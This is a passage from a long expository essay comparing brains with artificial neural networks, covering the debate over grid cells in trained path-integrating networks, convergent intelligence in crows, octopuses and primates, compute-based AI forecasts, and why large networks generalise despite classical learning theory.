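In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues set out to explain when such patterns appear. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they described both of the 2018 networks as poor matches for real grid cells. Cueva and Wei's grids were square, while real ones are hexagonal (each firing spot has six equally distant neighbours). DeepMind's units looked no more like grids than smoothed random noise did, and the network couldn't track positions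 outside its training room. A simpler network did much better once Sorscher and colleagues stopped its units from having negative activity, and many of them formed clear hexagonal grids.

### What Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete changed

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks on path integration. They varied settings that have nothing to do with the task, including the type of unit, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 cm in a simulated room 2.2 m across. They used a lenient test for grids, counting a network as possibly having them if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

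Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had even one grid-like unit. Whether grids appeared depended almost entirely on the form in which the networks had to output position. Networks that output ordinary coordinates, or distance and angle, developed no grids. Neither did networks that had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a smooth bump of activity around its preferred spot. Grids appeared when the simulated place cells also had a surround, a ring of negative values around the bump.

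A simplified one-dimensional example shows why the surround matters. Multiplying a pattern of activity by a target at each position and adding up the results measures how well the two match. Each wave in the table has its peak at the centre of the target.

| Pattern of activity along a line | Match with a plain bump (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) | Match with a bump and surround (−2, 1, 2, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
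| The same everywhere | 4 | 0 |
| A wave that repeats every 8 positions | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A wave that repeats every 4 positions | 2 | 6 |

The plain bump best matches a flat pattern, while the bump with a surround best matches a wave with a particular spacing. A network trained to produce bumps with surrounds therefore tends to learn waves with that spacing. Three waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid, and Sorscher and colleagues showed mathematically why forbidding negative activity favours this combination.

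In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the width of the bump determined the spacing of the grid. Because the programmer chose that width, the networks couldn't be used to predict the spacing in animals. Each network also learned only one spacing, whereas animals have several modules with different spacings. The grids disappeared when the researchers gave the simulated place cells varied sizes and several bumps each, as real place cells have, although the networks still tracked position just as well.

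The exact shape of the surround also mattered. The earlier papers described one formula for it, but their code used a slightly different one. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with targets from the described family, concentrating on the range where theory predicted grids. Only one did as well as networks trained with the formula in the code. Two others with the same settings as that network, but different random starting weights, did worse.

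### The modellers' reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that none of this contradicted their theory, because hexagonal grids appeared "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and were absent when it predicted they should be. Their theory did include the surround as a condition, and the summary of their 2023 paper calls it essential.

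The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They objected that other researchers had picked an implausible target because it led to grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to path-integrate. They said they had never complained that the networks needed careful tuning. They also disputed how robust the grids were. The modellers had shown grids for bumps between 11 and 13 cm wide, but the critics tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids often vanished.

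I think the critics are right about what the networks show. Sorscher and colleagues themselves found that a network with no velocity input, which can't path-integrate, develops hexagonal grids if it has the right targets and no negative values. Networks with those targets can develop grids with or without path integration, while networks trained on plain bumps rarely develop them even if they path-integrate well. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the appearance of grids provides hardly any evidence that path integration produced them.

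The modellers' theory could still be right about the brain if real place cells have such a surround, but recordings don't indicate that they do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested the theory's assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* and concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

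### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed the dispute in 2026 and found a more specific role for path integration. Networks that only have to represent position can develop hexagonal grids, but the grids fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other, which neuroscientists don't see in animals. When a network also has to path-integrate, its grids line up, as they do within a real module. This makes sense in the corridor example, since one rule for taking a step works only if all the cells in a module repeat in the same way.

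Several modules appear only after a further change. Many training procedures keep rewarding a network for making two positions more distinct, even if they are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell, Whittington and colleagues used a penalty that shrinks as the difference between the two activity patterns grows:

penalty = *e*^(−*d*²/2)

Here *d* is the difference, in suitable units. Raising *d* from 1 to 2 cuts the penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, but raising *d* from 3 to 4 lowers the penalty by only about 0.01. The network therefore does best by separating the positions it is most likely to confuse, and several modules are a good way to do this. Dorrell and Whittington knew of only two models in which several modules emerged as the best solution without being built in, and both used this penalty.

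Even the networks with good grids seem to track position differently from a rat. In standard recurrent networks, units that fire in parallel bands do the path integration, with each group following movement in one direction. The grid units are a by-product, and the network can track its position without them. No trained network has yet developed the mechanism used in hand-designed models, where cells that respond to both position and direction shift the network's activity. Bowers's objection about vision applies here too, because the networks reproduce the rat's grid cells without reproducing how it tracks position.

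The claim that rats use grid cells for path integration is also less certain than it once seemed. Damaging the grid system impairs path integration, but it is hard to damage grid cells alone or to stop an animal from using other cues. Reviewers for the journal eLife said that Dorrell and Whittington had overstated this evidence, and the two agreed to moderate their claims. One reviewer also warned against adjusting a model's settings until it produces grid cells while using the same model to discover what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington argued that this was not a serious fault, because nearly every theory has settings that researchers fit to data.

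### Changing the arbitrary choices

Both disputes suggest the same test, in which researchers list the choices they made for convenience, change them one at a time, and check whether the network still matches the brain. If the match disappears when an arbitrary choice is changed, it may have depended on the designer as much as AM's mathematics depended on Lisp.

Edge detectors pass this test, since they appear in networks with many different designs and learning aims. The match between the order of a network's layers and the order of brain areas is less consistent. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks with the same design but different training. For most tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1. But the two areas matched the same layer in a network with random weights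 and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. So the design alone doesn't produce the ordering, and the network has to learn a suitable task.

The choice of training task can also be arbitrary. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like patterns in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that grids are an effective code in general. It could equally mean that the usual criteria for calling a unit grid-like are too easy to meet, since smoothed noise scores about as well as DeepMind's units did.

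Researchers should also vary the measure of similarity. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues used regression to predict neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mice from networks trained with the surround. The networks predicted one mouse's neurons nearly as well as other mice's neurons did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks have few grid units and only one module. They suggested that regression favours networks whose activity varies in many independent ways, because it then has more ingredients to combine. A common measure of this is

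effective dimensionality = (sum of the variances)² ÷ sum of the squared variances

where each variance belongs to one independent direction of activity. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If one direction has a variance of 7 and the other three have 1 each, the result is 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9, because most of the activity varies in one way. Networks with higher effective dimensionality did predict mouse neurons better, and other laboratories found a similar relationship for macaque vision and human hearing. This is only a correlation, and a brain-like network might have high dimensionality for good reasons. But a fair comparison would include networks with equally rich activity that learned something irrelevant.

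A match that fails the test can still be real, because the brain may use the same unusual setting. Dorrell and Whittington make this point about the narrow range of settings that produce grids. Recordings can show whether the brain does so, as they did when neuroscientists looked for the surround in real place cells. Adding a constraint that has some independent justification is also better than choosing a target because it works. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) describes one such constraint, under which a step of a given length changes the network's activity by the same amount whatever its direction. This constraint produces hexagonal grids in several types of network.

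Agreement among artificial networks can help show which choices are arbitrary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations that recur across different networks as one sign that a general theory is possible. Such a theory might predict edge detectors from the statistics of photographs, but there would be much less reason for it to predict grid cells, which most of the 11,000 networks did not develop.

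## Crows, octopuses and primates as separate examples

Two species can have similar brains because they inherited them from a common ancestor, just as two image networks can be similar because engineers copied each other's work. The most useful animals for a general theory of intelligence are therefore clever species whose last common ancestor wasn't clever. The usual candidates fall into three groups: monkeys and apes, crows and parrots, and octopuses. These groups count as three separate examples of any feature of intelligence that each evolved independently, but as only one example of any feature they all inherited from a common ancestor.

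### Three kinds of brain

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system.

In mammals, the cerebral cortex handles most complex tasks. It is a layered sheet of neurons that develops from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons instead. An octopus has no pallium. Its brain forms a ring around its gullet, and about two-thirds of the animal's neurons are in its arms.

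*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, rates the abilities of crows and parrots as equal to those of chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. This is partly because birds' neurons are packed more tightly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method for counting neurons that involves dissolving brain tissue into a liquid containing loose cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons, and counting a sample. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method on 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

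| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Neurons in total | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | about 30 million years ago | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | about 100 million years ago | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | about 320 million years ago | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 320 million years ago | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
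| Common octopus | at least 560 million years ago | 0.5 billion | no equivalent |

Total neuron counts can be misleading. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs about a quarter as much.

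### What the animals can do

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether apes can plan. They taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of a device. They then let each ape into a room where it could pick up suitable and unsuitable tools but couldn't reach the device. The ape had to leave after a few minutes, and when it returned an hour later it could use the device, but only with a tool it had taken away and brought back. The apes took and brought back suitable tools more often than expected by chance, and in a second experiment they managed it after a 14-hour delay.

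In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens a similar test. The ravens learned to open a puzzle box with a stone. Later, after the box was removed, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several distractors. Most of the time they took the stone and used it when the box came back, even if that was 17 hours later. They did about as well with a token they could exchange for food.

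Wild ravens don't normally use tools or barter, so the birds in the experiment weren't just following an instinct. This makes the experiment better evidence than the best-known story about crows, which Shulman and Bostrom also cite. A New Caledonian crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull up a bucket of food. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of this species often bend flexible twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying an existing habit to wire.

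The planning experiments have a weakness too. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a simple learner that reproduced the main results for both apes and ravens without foresight. In training, the tool had led to food, so the learner came to value the tool itself, much as a TD learner comes to value the light that precedes the juice. If apes and ravens learn this way, they still behave alike, but the experiments don't show that both evolved planning.

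Octopuses need different tests because their bodies are so different. Their arms can do much without the brain, and some researchers doubted that the brain could keep track of where an arm was. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze with three compartments and visibly marked the one that held food. The octopus had to reach in with one arm through a tube that led out of the water, so the arm couldn't follow the taste of the food. Most of the octopuses learned to guide the arm by sight. The experiment is good evidence of learning and control but not of planning. It doesn't show whether octopuses have converged with apes and ravens on the same ability.

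### Whether birds and mammals evolved the same circuit twice

Birds and mammals could have inherited the circuits behind their intelligence from their common ancestor, which already had a pallium. In both groups, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in the pallium. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to the second, which combines them. The third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The matching neurons in birds and mammals use several of the same genes and have similar electrical properties. Some biologists concluded from these similarities that the common ancestor had this circuit.

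In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared how the circuit develops in chicks, geckos and mice. To mark the neurons that formed at different ages, they injected chick embryos at three ages with a chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA. In one of the chick's two circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other neurons of the cortex form before them. This chick circuit also grows from a different part of the embryo's pallium than the mouse cortex does. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, mature into different types in chicks and mice, while inhibitory neurons have stayed much the same.

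Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) reports that these circuits probably evolved separately in the two groups and converged. The circuits do similar jobs, but bird and mammal embryos build them in very different ways. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared them to the wings of birds and bats.

This conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. The gecko complicates that conclusion because it has two circuits, one that forms in the same order as the mouse cortex and another that forms like the chick's. Another 2025 paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, while most excitatory types outside the hippocampus have diverged, though some in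 birds resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. That paper also found that two regions of the bird pallium start out in different places and end up using many of the same genes. If similar gene activity can arise twice inside one brain, it isn't strong evidence that two species inherited a circuit. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that biologists still disagree about which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates.

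Most of the excitatory part of this small circuit seems more likely to have evolved separately, but the inhibitory part was probably inherited from a common ancestor.

Birds are also useful as an exception to the link neuroscientists once drew between advanced thought and the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. *Conscious birds*, another 2025 review, describes similar layers and columns in the bird pallium, but only in the areas that process sensory input. If the areas birds use for more complex tasks lack this structure, a theory of intelligence shouldn't require a layered cortex.

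### What the three groups inherited

Apes, ravens and octopuses all have neurons that send electrical pulses and pass signals across synapses, using many of the same chemicals, such as glutamate and dopamine. They inherited these features from their wormlike common ancestor, so the three groups supply only one example of them, however many species biologists examine. We therefore can't learn whether intelligence needs neurons by surveying clever animals.

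Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once. Some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, though others dispute this. A second origin would make neurons look easier to evolve, but it wouldn't add another example of advanced intelligence.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately and that may be hard to replace. They are many neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information, a region that does the work of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to these areas, and similar patterns of activity when the animal holds something in mind. Neuroscientists found these features by looking in birds for what they already knew from mammals, which makes matches easier to find. The list also covers only vertebrates, so octopuses would be a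 better test. They can't have the first feature in this form because they have no pallium.

Octopuses share at least one method of learning with mammals. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that repeated stimulation strengthens connections in the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain involved in learning and memory. This also happens in the mammalian hippocampus, but partly through different chemical steps. In Marr's terms, octopuses and mammals seem to have converged on the same procedure, using hardware only partly inherited from a common ancestor.

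### Why our own case says little

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to build human-level AI. The argument assumes that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence can't establish how easily intelligence evolves. They compare a world where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. This is called an observer selection effect.

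That reasoning depends on how we should treat our own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

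Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it is 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. The two factors of 100 then cancel, and heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it could outweigh evidence of a trillion trillion to one against this view. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. Anyone who rejects the assumption has to look at the evolutionary record.

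### What other clever animals add

The evolutionary record is useful where it concerns things that humans didn't need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose it evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Humans could exist in either case, so finding echolocation on Earth raises the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by a factor of 100. Crows and octopuses are evidence for the same reason, since our existence didn't require ravens to be good at puzzles. The abilities of crows and octopuses count against the idea that complex learning and memory are extremely hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system.

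The separate evolution of intelligence in crows, octopuses and primates doesn't show that the conditions they all share were likely. The laws of physics, the Earth's geology, the first neurons or some obscure feature of the animals' wormlike common ancestor could each have involved enormous luck. Traits that evolve separately can still depend on a shared inheritance. Eyes of very different designs evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and many rely on a gene called *PAX6*, both of which the common ancestor already had.

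A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to human level, much as engineers couldn't extend a chess program to other kinds of thinking. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations for why octopuses, crows and elephants are clever. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or the last step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human may be very hard, or the animals' common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was easy to extend.

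No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not mean that the last step is hard. Modern humans drove the other human species to extinction, or at least took over their way of life. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, it will be alone even if the step is easy.

Timing provides some further evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete all of them,

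share that finish by a given time = (fraction of the habitable period used)^(number of hard steps)

Humans appeared after about 80% of the Earth's habitable period, if the Sun leaves it habitable for another 1.1 billion years. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets where it evolved would have reached it as early as Earth did. With 100 hard steps, the figure would be about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, though the calculation doesn't limit how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom think at most one came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

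### Brains and networks on one scale

Comparisons between animals would be more useful if they could also include artificial networks. In 2022 the engineer Jacob Cannell tried to compare both using a single number, the total computation a system performs while it learns. He looked at six whole brains, two parts of brains and nine artificial networks. He claimed that, among reasonably efficient designs, more computation in training means more intelligence, and that he knew of no equally simple measure that worked as well.

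For a brain, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by an assumed 100 operations a second and by the number of seconds the animal takes to mature. For most of the artificial networks, he used published estimates.

| System | Computation in training | How Cannell estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² operations | 2 × 10¹² synapses × 100 per second × 10⁸ seconds (about three years) |
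| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model | 3 × 10²³ operations | Published estimate of its training |

Cannell estimated 10²⁵ for the human brain and 10¹⁷ for a honey bee's. He thought his figures for brains were accurate to within about a factor of ten, but they depend heavily on his assumptions. The raven's 2 × 10¹² synapses come from the neuron count by Olkowicz and colleagues and a guess of 1,000 synapses per neuron. The rate of 100 operations a second is close to a synapse's maximum. Cannell put the average in a human brain at about one a second, but counted each of the brain's sparse signals as about 100 of a network's operations. Without that adjustment, the raven's figure would drop to 2 × 10²⁰, below the 5 × 10²⁰ he gave for AlphaGo, which can only play Go.

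Cannell also ranked the systems' intelligence by his own judgment, and most of the networks do such different things that any ranking of them is doubtful. Each estimate covers only one lifetime and omits whatever evolution had already built into the brain. Computation isn't sufficient for intelligence either. The computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which Cannell listed for contrast, learned nothing despite performing about 5,000 times as many operations as a human brain does in its training.

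### Whether brains can predict how much computing AI needs

Forecasters had made similar estimates for decades. In 1988 Moravec calculated that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected human-level AI around 2010. According to Yudkowsky, the largest computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating all the neural computation of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending mostly on how detailed the simulation of each neuron needs to be.

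In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, combined several estimates of this kind in a report. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* summarises the report's forecast as a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. In his view, the same reasoning sounds better for computation only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AI would use it. He added that the amount of computation AI requires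 falls as researchers learn more about how to build it, and that we can't learn from biology how fast it falls.

Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that events had mostly supported Cotra's method. He had understood Yudkowsky to expect a new kind of AI that would make the calculations irrelevant, and none had appeared. AI had improved mainly through more computation and steady gains in efficiency, roughly in line with the scaling laws (regular relations between a network's size, training and performance). Cotra's date now looked about twenty years too late, but Alexander attributed most of the error to one input. She had assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 30% more effective a year, and the actual gain was about 200%. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander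 granted that the choice of brain-based estimates might have been lucky.

The rate of efficiency improvement that rescues Cotra's forecast also supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. If efficiency triples every year, then after six years a network needs only about 1/730 of the computation to reach the same performance. The amount of computation needed to match a raven therefore can't be fixed, because it depends on how well engineers understand what they are doing. Scale has been a good predictor of how much each large network will improve on the last, since successive networks have similar designs. Comparing a network with a raven would require knowing how much each operation contributes to the raven's performance, which Cannell and everyone else have so far had to guess.

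## Large neural networks and the theory of learning

A raven and a language model would be easier to compare if researchers could explain how either of them learns. Before anyone built a very large neural network, researchers had a theory of learning that many of them took to mean such networks would do badly on new examples. Engineers built them anyway, and the networks did well on new examples. Theorists have since argued about whether the theory was wrong or had been misread.

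### Why a huge network should have failed

A learner generalises if it does well on examples it hasn't seen. Statisticians taught that a model with too few parameters (adjustable numbers, such as a network's weights) can't capture the pattern in its data, while one with too many can also fit chance details that won't recur, which they call overfitting. On this view, as a model grows, its error on new examples should fall and then rise, in a U-shaped curve.

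A formula with five coefficients can fit 2, 4, 6, 8 perfectly and then give 58 as the next number. Infinitely many such formulas fit perfectly because they have more coefficients than there are numbers to fit, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect a sensible fifth number.

Learning theorists made this worry exact. Suppose a learner chooses from a fixed list of *H* functions and finds one that gets all *n* training examples right. A function that is wrong in a fraction ε of all cases has a chance of at most *e*^(−ε*n*) of getting through *n* random examples without a mistake. With *H* functions on the list, the chance that any function this bad gets through is at most *H* times as large. Limiting that chance to 1% gives a guarantee:

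error on new examples ≤ (ln *H* + ln 100) ÷ *n*

With 1,000 functions and 1,000 examples, the error is at most about 1.2%. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights can compute up to 2^52,800,000 functions. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives an upper limit of 732 on its error rate, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Networks that memorised random labels

The network with 1.65 million weights is real. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained it and several others on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They then replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a cat might be labeled a ship, and trained the same networks again. Nothing in the pictures could now help a network predict the label of a new picture.

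| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new pictures, real labels | Accuracy on new pictures, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 1.65 million | 86% | 10% |
| Small version of AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76% | 10% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52% | 10% |

In all six cases, the network got at least 99.8% of its training examples right. Zhang and colleagues had expected training on random labels to fail or slow down badly, but it took only a little longer, with no change to the settings. The networks also memorised labels for pictures of pure noise. A larger network learned 95% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. When only some labels were random, the networks memorised those and still learned the real pattern from the rest, though less well as the share of random labels grew.

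The two runs of each network had the same design, training method and number of examples. But for the Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation of good generalisation based only on the design and training method can't account for this difference. This rules out several standard explanations, including one based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum for these networks, so it gives no useful limit on the gap between training and test accuracy.

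*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rebuts the natural reply that training confines a network to a small, simple part of what it could compute. A learner restricted to simple functions would have made many mistakes on the random labels even in training. The networks made almost none, so the set of functions they can learn isn't simple.

Engineers also use techniques called regularisation to discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that the Inception network generalised fairly well without these techniques, reaching 86% accuracy, and that using two of them together raised this only to 89%. The larger network still learned about 90% of its random labels with regularisation.

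### Double descent

The U-shaped curve turned out to be correct, but only up to a certain model size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested models larger than textbooks recommended. In their simplest case, a network learned only how to combine fixed random features, using 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. As they added features, the error on new digits fell and then rose. It peaked at 10,000 features, the smallest number that could fit every example exactly, where the network was useless for telling digits apart. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

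Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent. They also found it in ordinary networks trained by backpropagation. When they trained networks on 4,000 images of digits, with one output for each of the ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, showed the same kind of curve, so double descent isn't limited to neural networks.

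At the peak, the model has only just enough features to fit the data, so it has to use all of them, however unsuitable, and some get very large weights. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find a fit with small weights, which is usually smooth. Belkin and colleagues demonstrated this with ten points on a graph. The overall size of the weights was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

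The number sequence works in a similar way. The squares of the coefficients add up to 17,212 in the formula that continues with 58, and to 4 in the formula 2*k*. A learner that picks the formula with the smallest total among all those that fit would continue the sequence with about 10.5. It has as many coefficients as before, but it now prefers some formulas to others, and in this case the preference is a good one.

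Other researchers had seen parts of the double descent curve earlier. Belkin and colleagues suggest that it long went unnoticed because statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features and regularisation hides the peak. People who believed the theory had little reason to build systems that would have shown its limits.

Belkin and colleagues doubted that the second descent applied to the largest image collections. They estimated that fitting a million pictures in 1,000 categories would take about a billion weights, more than most image networks had. That estimate seems too high for classification, since the network that learned 95% of a million random labels had only about 25 million weights. That network only had to score the right category highest, which is easier than matching a target value for every category.

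### Whether the older theory had the answer

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that these results need no new theory. He points out that much of this behaviour also occurs outside deep learning, and that frameworks several decades old can explain it. One of them is a family of guarantees called PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a simpler relative of these bounds. Instead of counting the functions, it uses the probability *P* that the learner gave to its chosen function before seeing any data:

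error on new examples ≤ (ln(1 ÷ *P*) + ln 100) ÷ *n*

If all *H* functions are equally probable, this is the same as the earlier formula. Suppose instead that the learner prefers simple functions and, like Solomonoff's predictor, assigns a probability of 2^−*l* to a function that takes *l* bits to describe. If a function that takes 5,000 bits (an invented figure) fits the real labels of all 50,000 photographs, its error on new ones is at most about 7%. Memorising 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a limit of 230% and so guarantees nothing. The learner is equally flexible in both cases, but the guarantee now depends on the labels, as it must to explain the random-label experiment.

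Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it favours some functions without excluding the others. He also calculated the marginal likelihood, which is closely related to these bounds and is roughly the probability a model assigns to the data before training. The marginal likelihood fell as he altered more of the labels, both for a modern image network and for a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method.

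This is a good answer to the claim that deep learning has refuted statistics. The theorems were right, but people mistook the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure, as many readers of Minsky and Papert had done with the perceptron. However, the older theory takes the learner's preference for some functions over others as given. It doesn't explain why a network trained by backpropagation should favour functions that suit photographs, and it didn't lead most researchers to expect bigger networks to be better. Simon and colleagues accept that networks have a bias towards simple functions, but say theorists still have to work out how training produces it. Wilson himself says deep learning remains mysterious in other ways.

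### One scaling law in numbers

Large language models raise a different puzzle. They have hundreds of billions of weights but train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they don't have more weights than data. What needs explaining is how regularly they improve. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts, and for language models it is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next). If training data and computing power aren't in short supply, the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, *N*:

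loss = constant × *N*^(−α)

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.076 for language models. The table starts from an invented loss of 3.00.

| Weights | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 2.52 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 2.11 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 1.77 | 17% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of weights cuts the loss by about 16%, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. If the exponent were 0.1, it would take only about 1,000 times as many. A theory that explained the shape of the curve but not the exponent would therefore leave out much of what an engineer wants to know. The law also can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero.

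One proposed geometrical explanation treats a network as dividing the space of possible inputs into *N* cells and making a separate estimate for each. If the inputs vary in only one way, doubling the number of cells halves their width. If they vary in *d* independent ways, halving the width takes 2^*d* times as many cells, so the width shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). If the loss is proportional to the square of the width, the exponent is 2/*d*, and an exponent of 0.076 means that text varies in about 26 independent ways. If the network fits a sloping surface inside each cell, the loss may be proportional to the fourth power of the width, which would make *d* about 53. Nobody has independently measured *d* for text accurately enough to choose between these estimates.

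Power laws can come from other sources too. Some patterns in language are common and many more are rare. If their frequencies follow a power law, a network that learns the common ones first will also improve according to a power law. Simon and colleagues list several such explanations, and add that the exponent may also depend on the network's design and training method. Theorists can derive the exponent in simplified models, where they choose the data and know its statistics, but they don't know which statistics matter for real text. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings, though they mention recent progress. Kleiber's law was in a similar position before West's group derived it.

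### Learning mechanics

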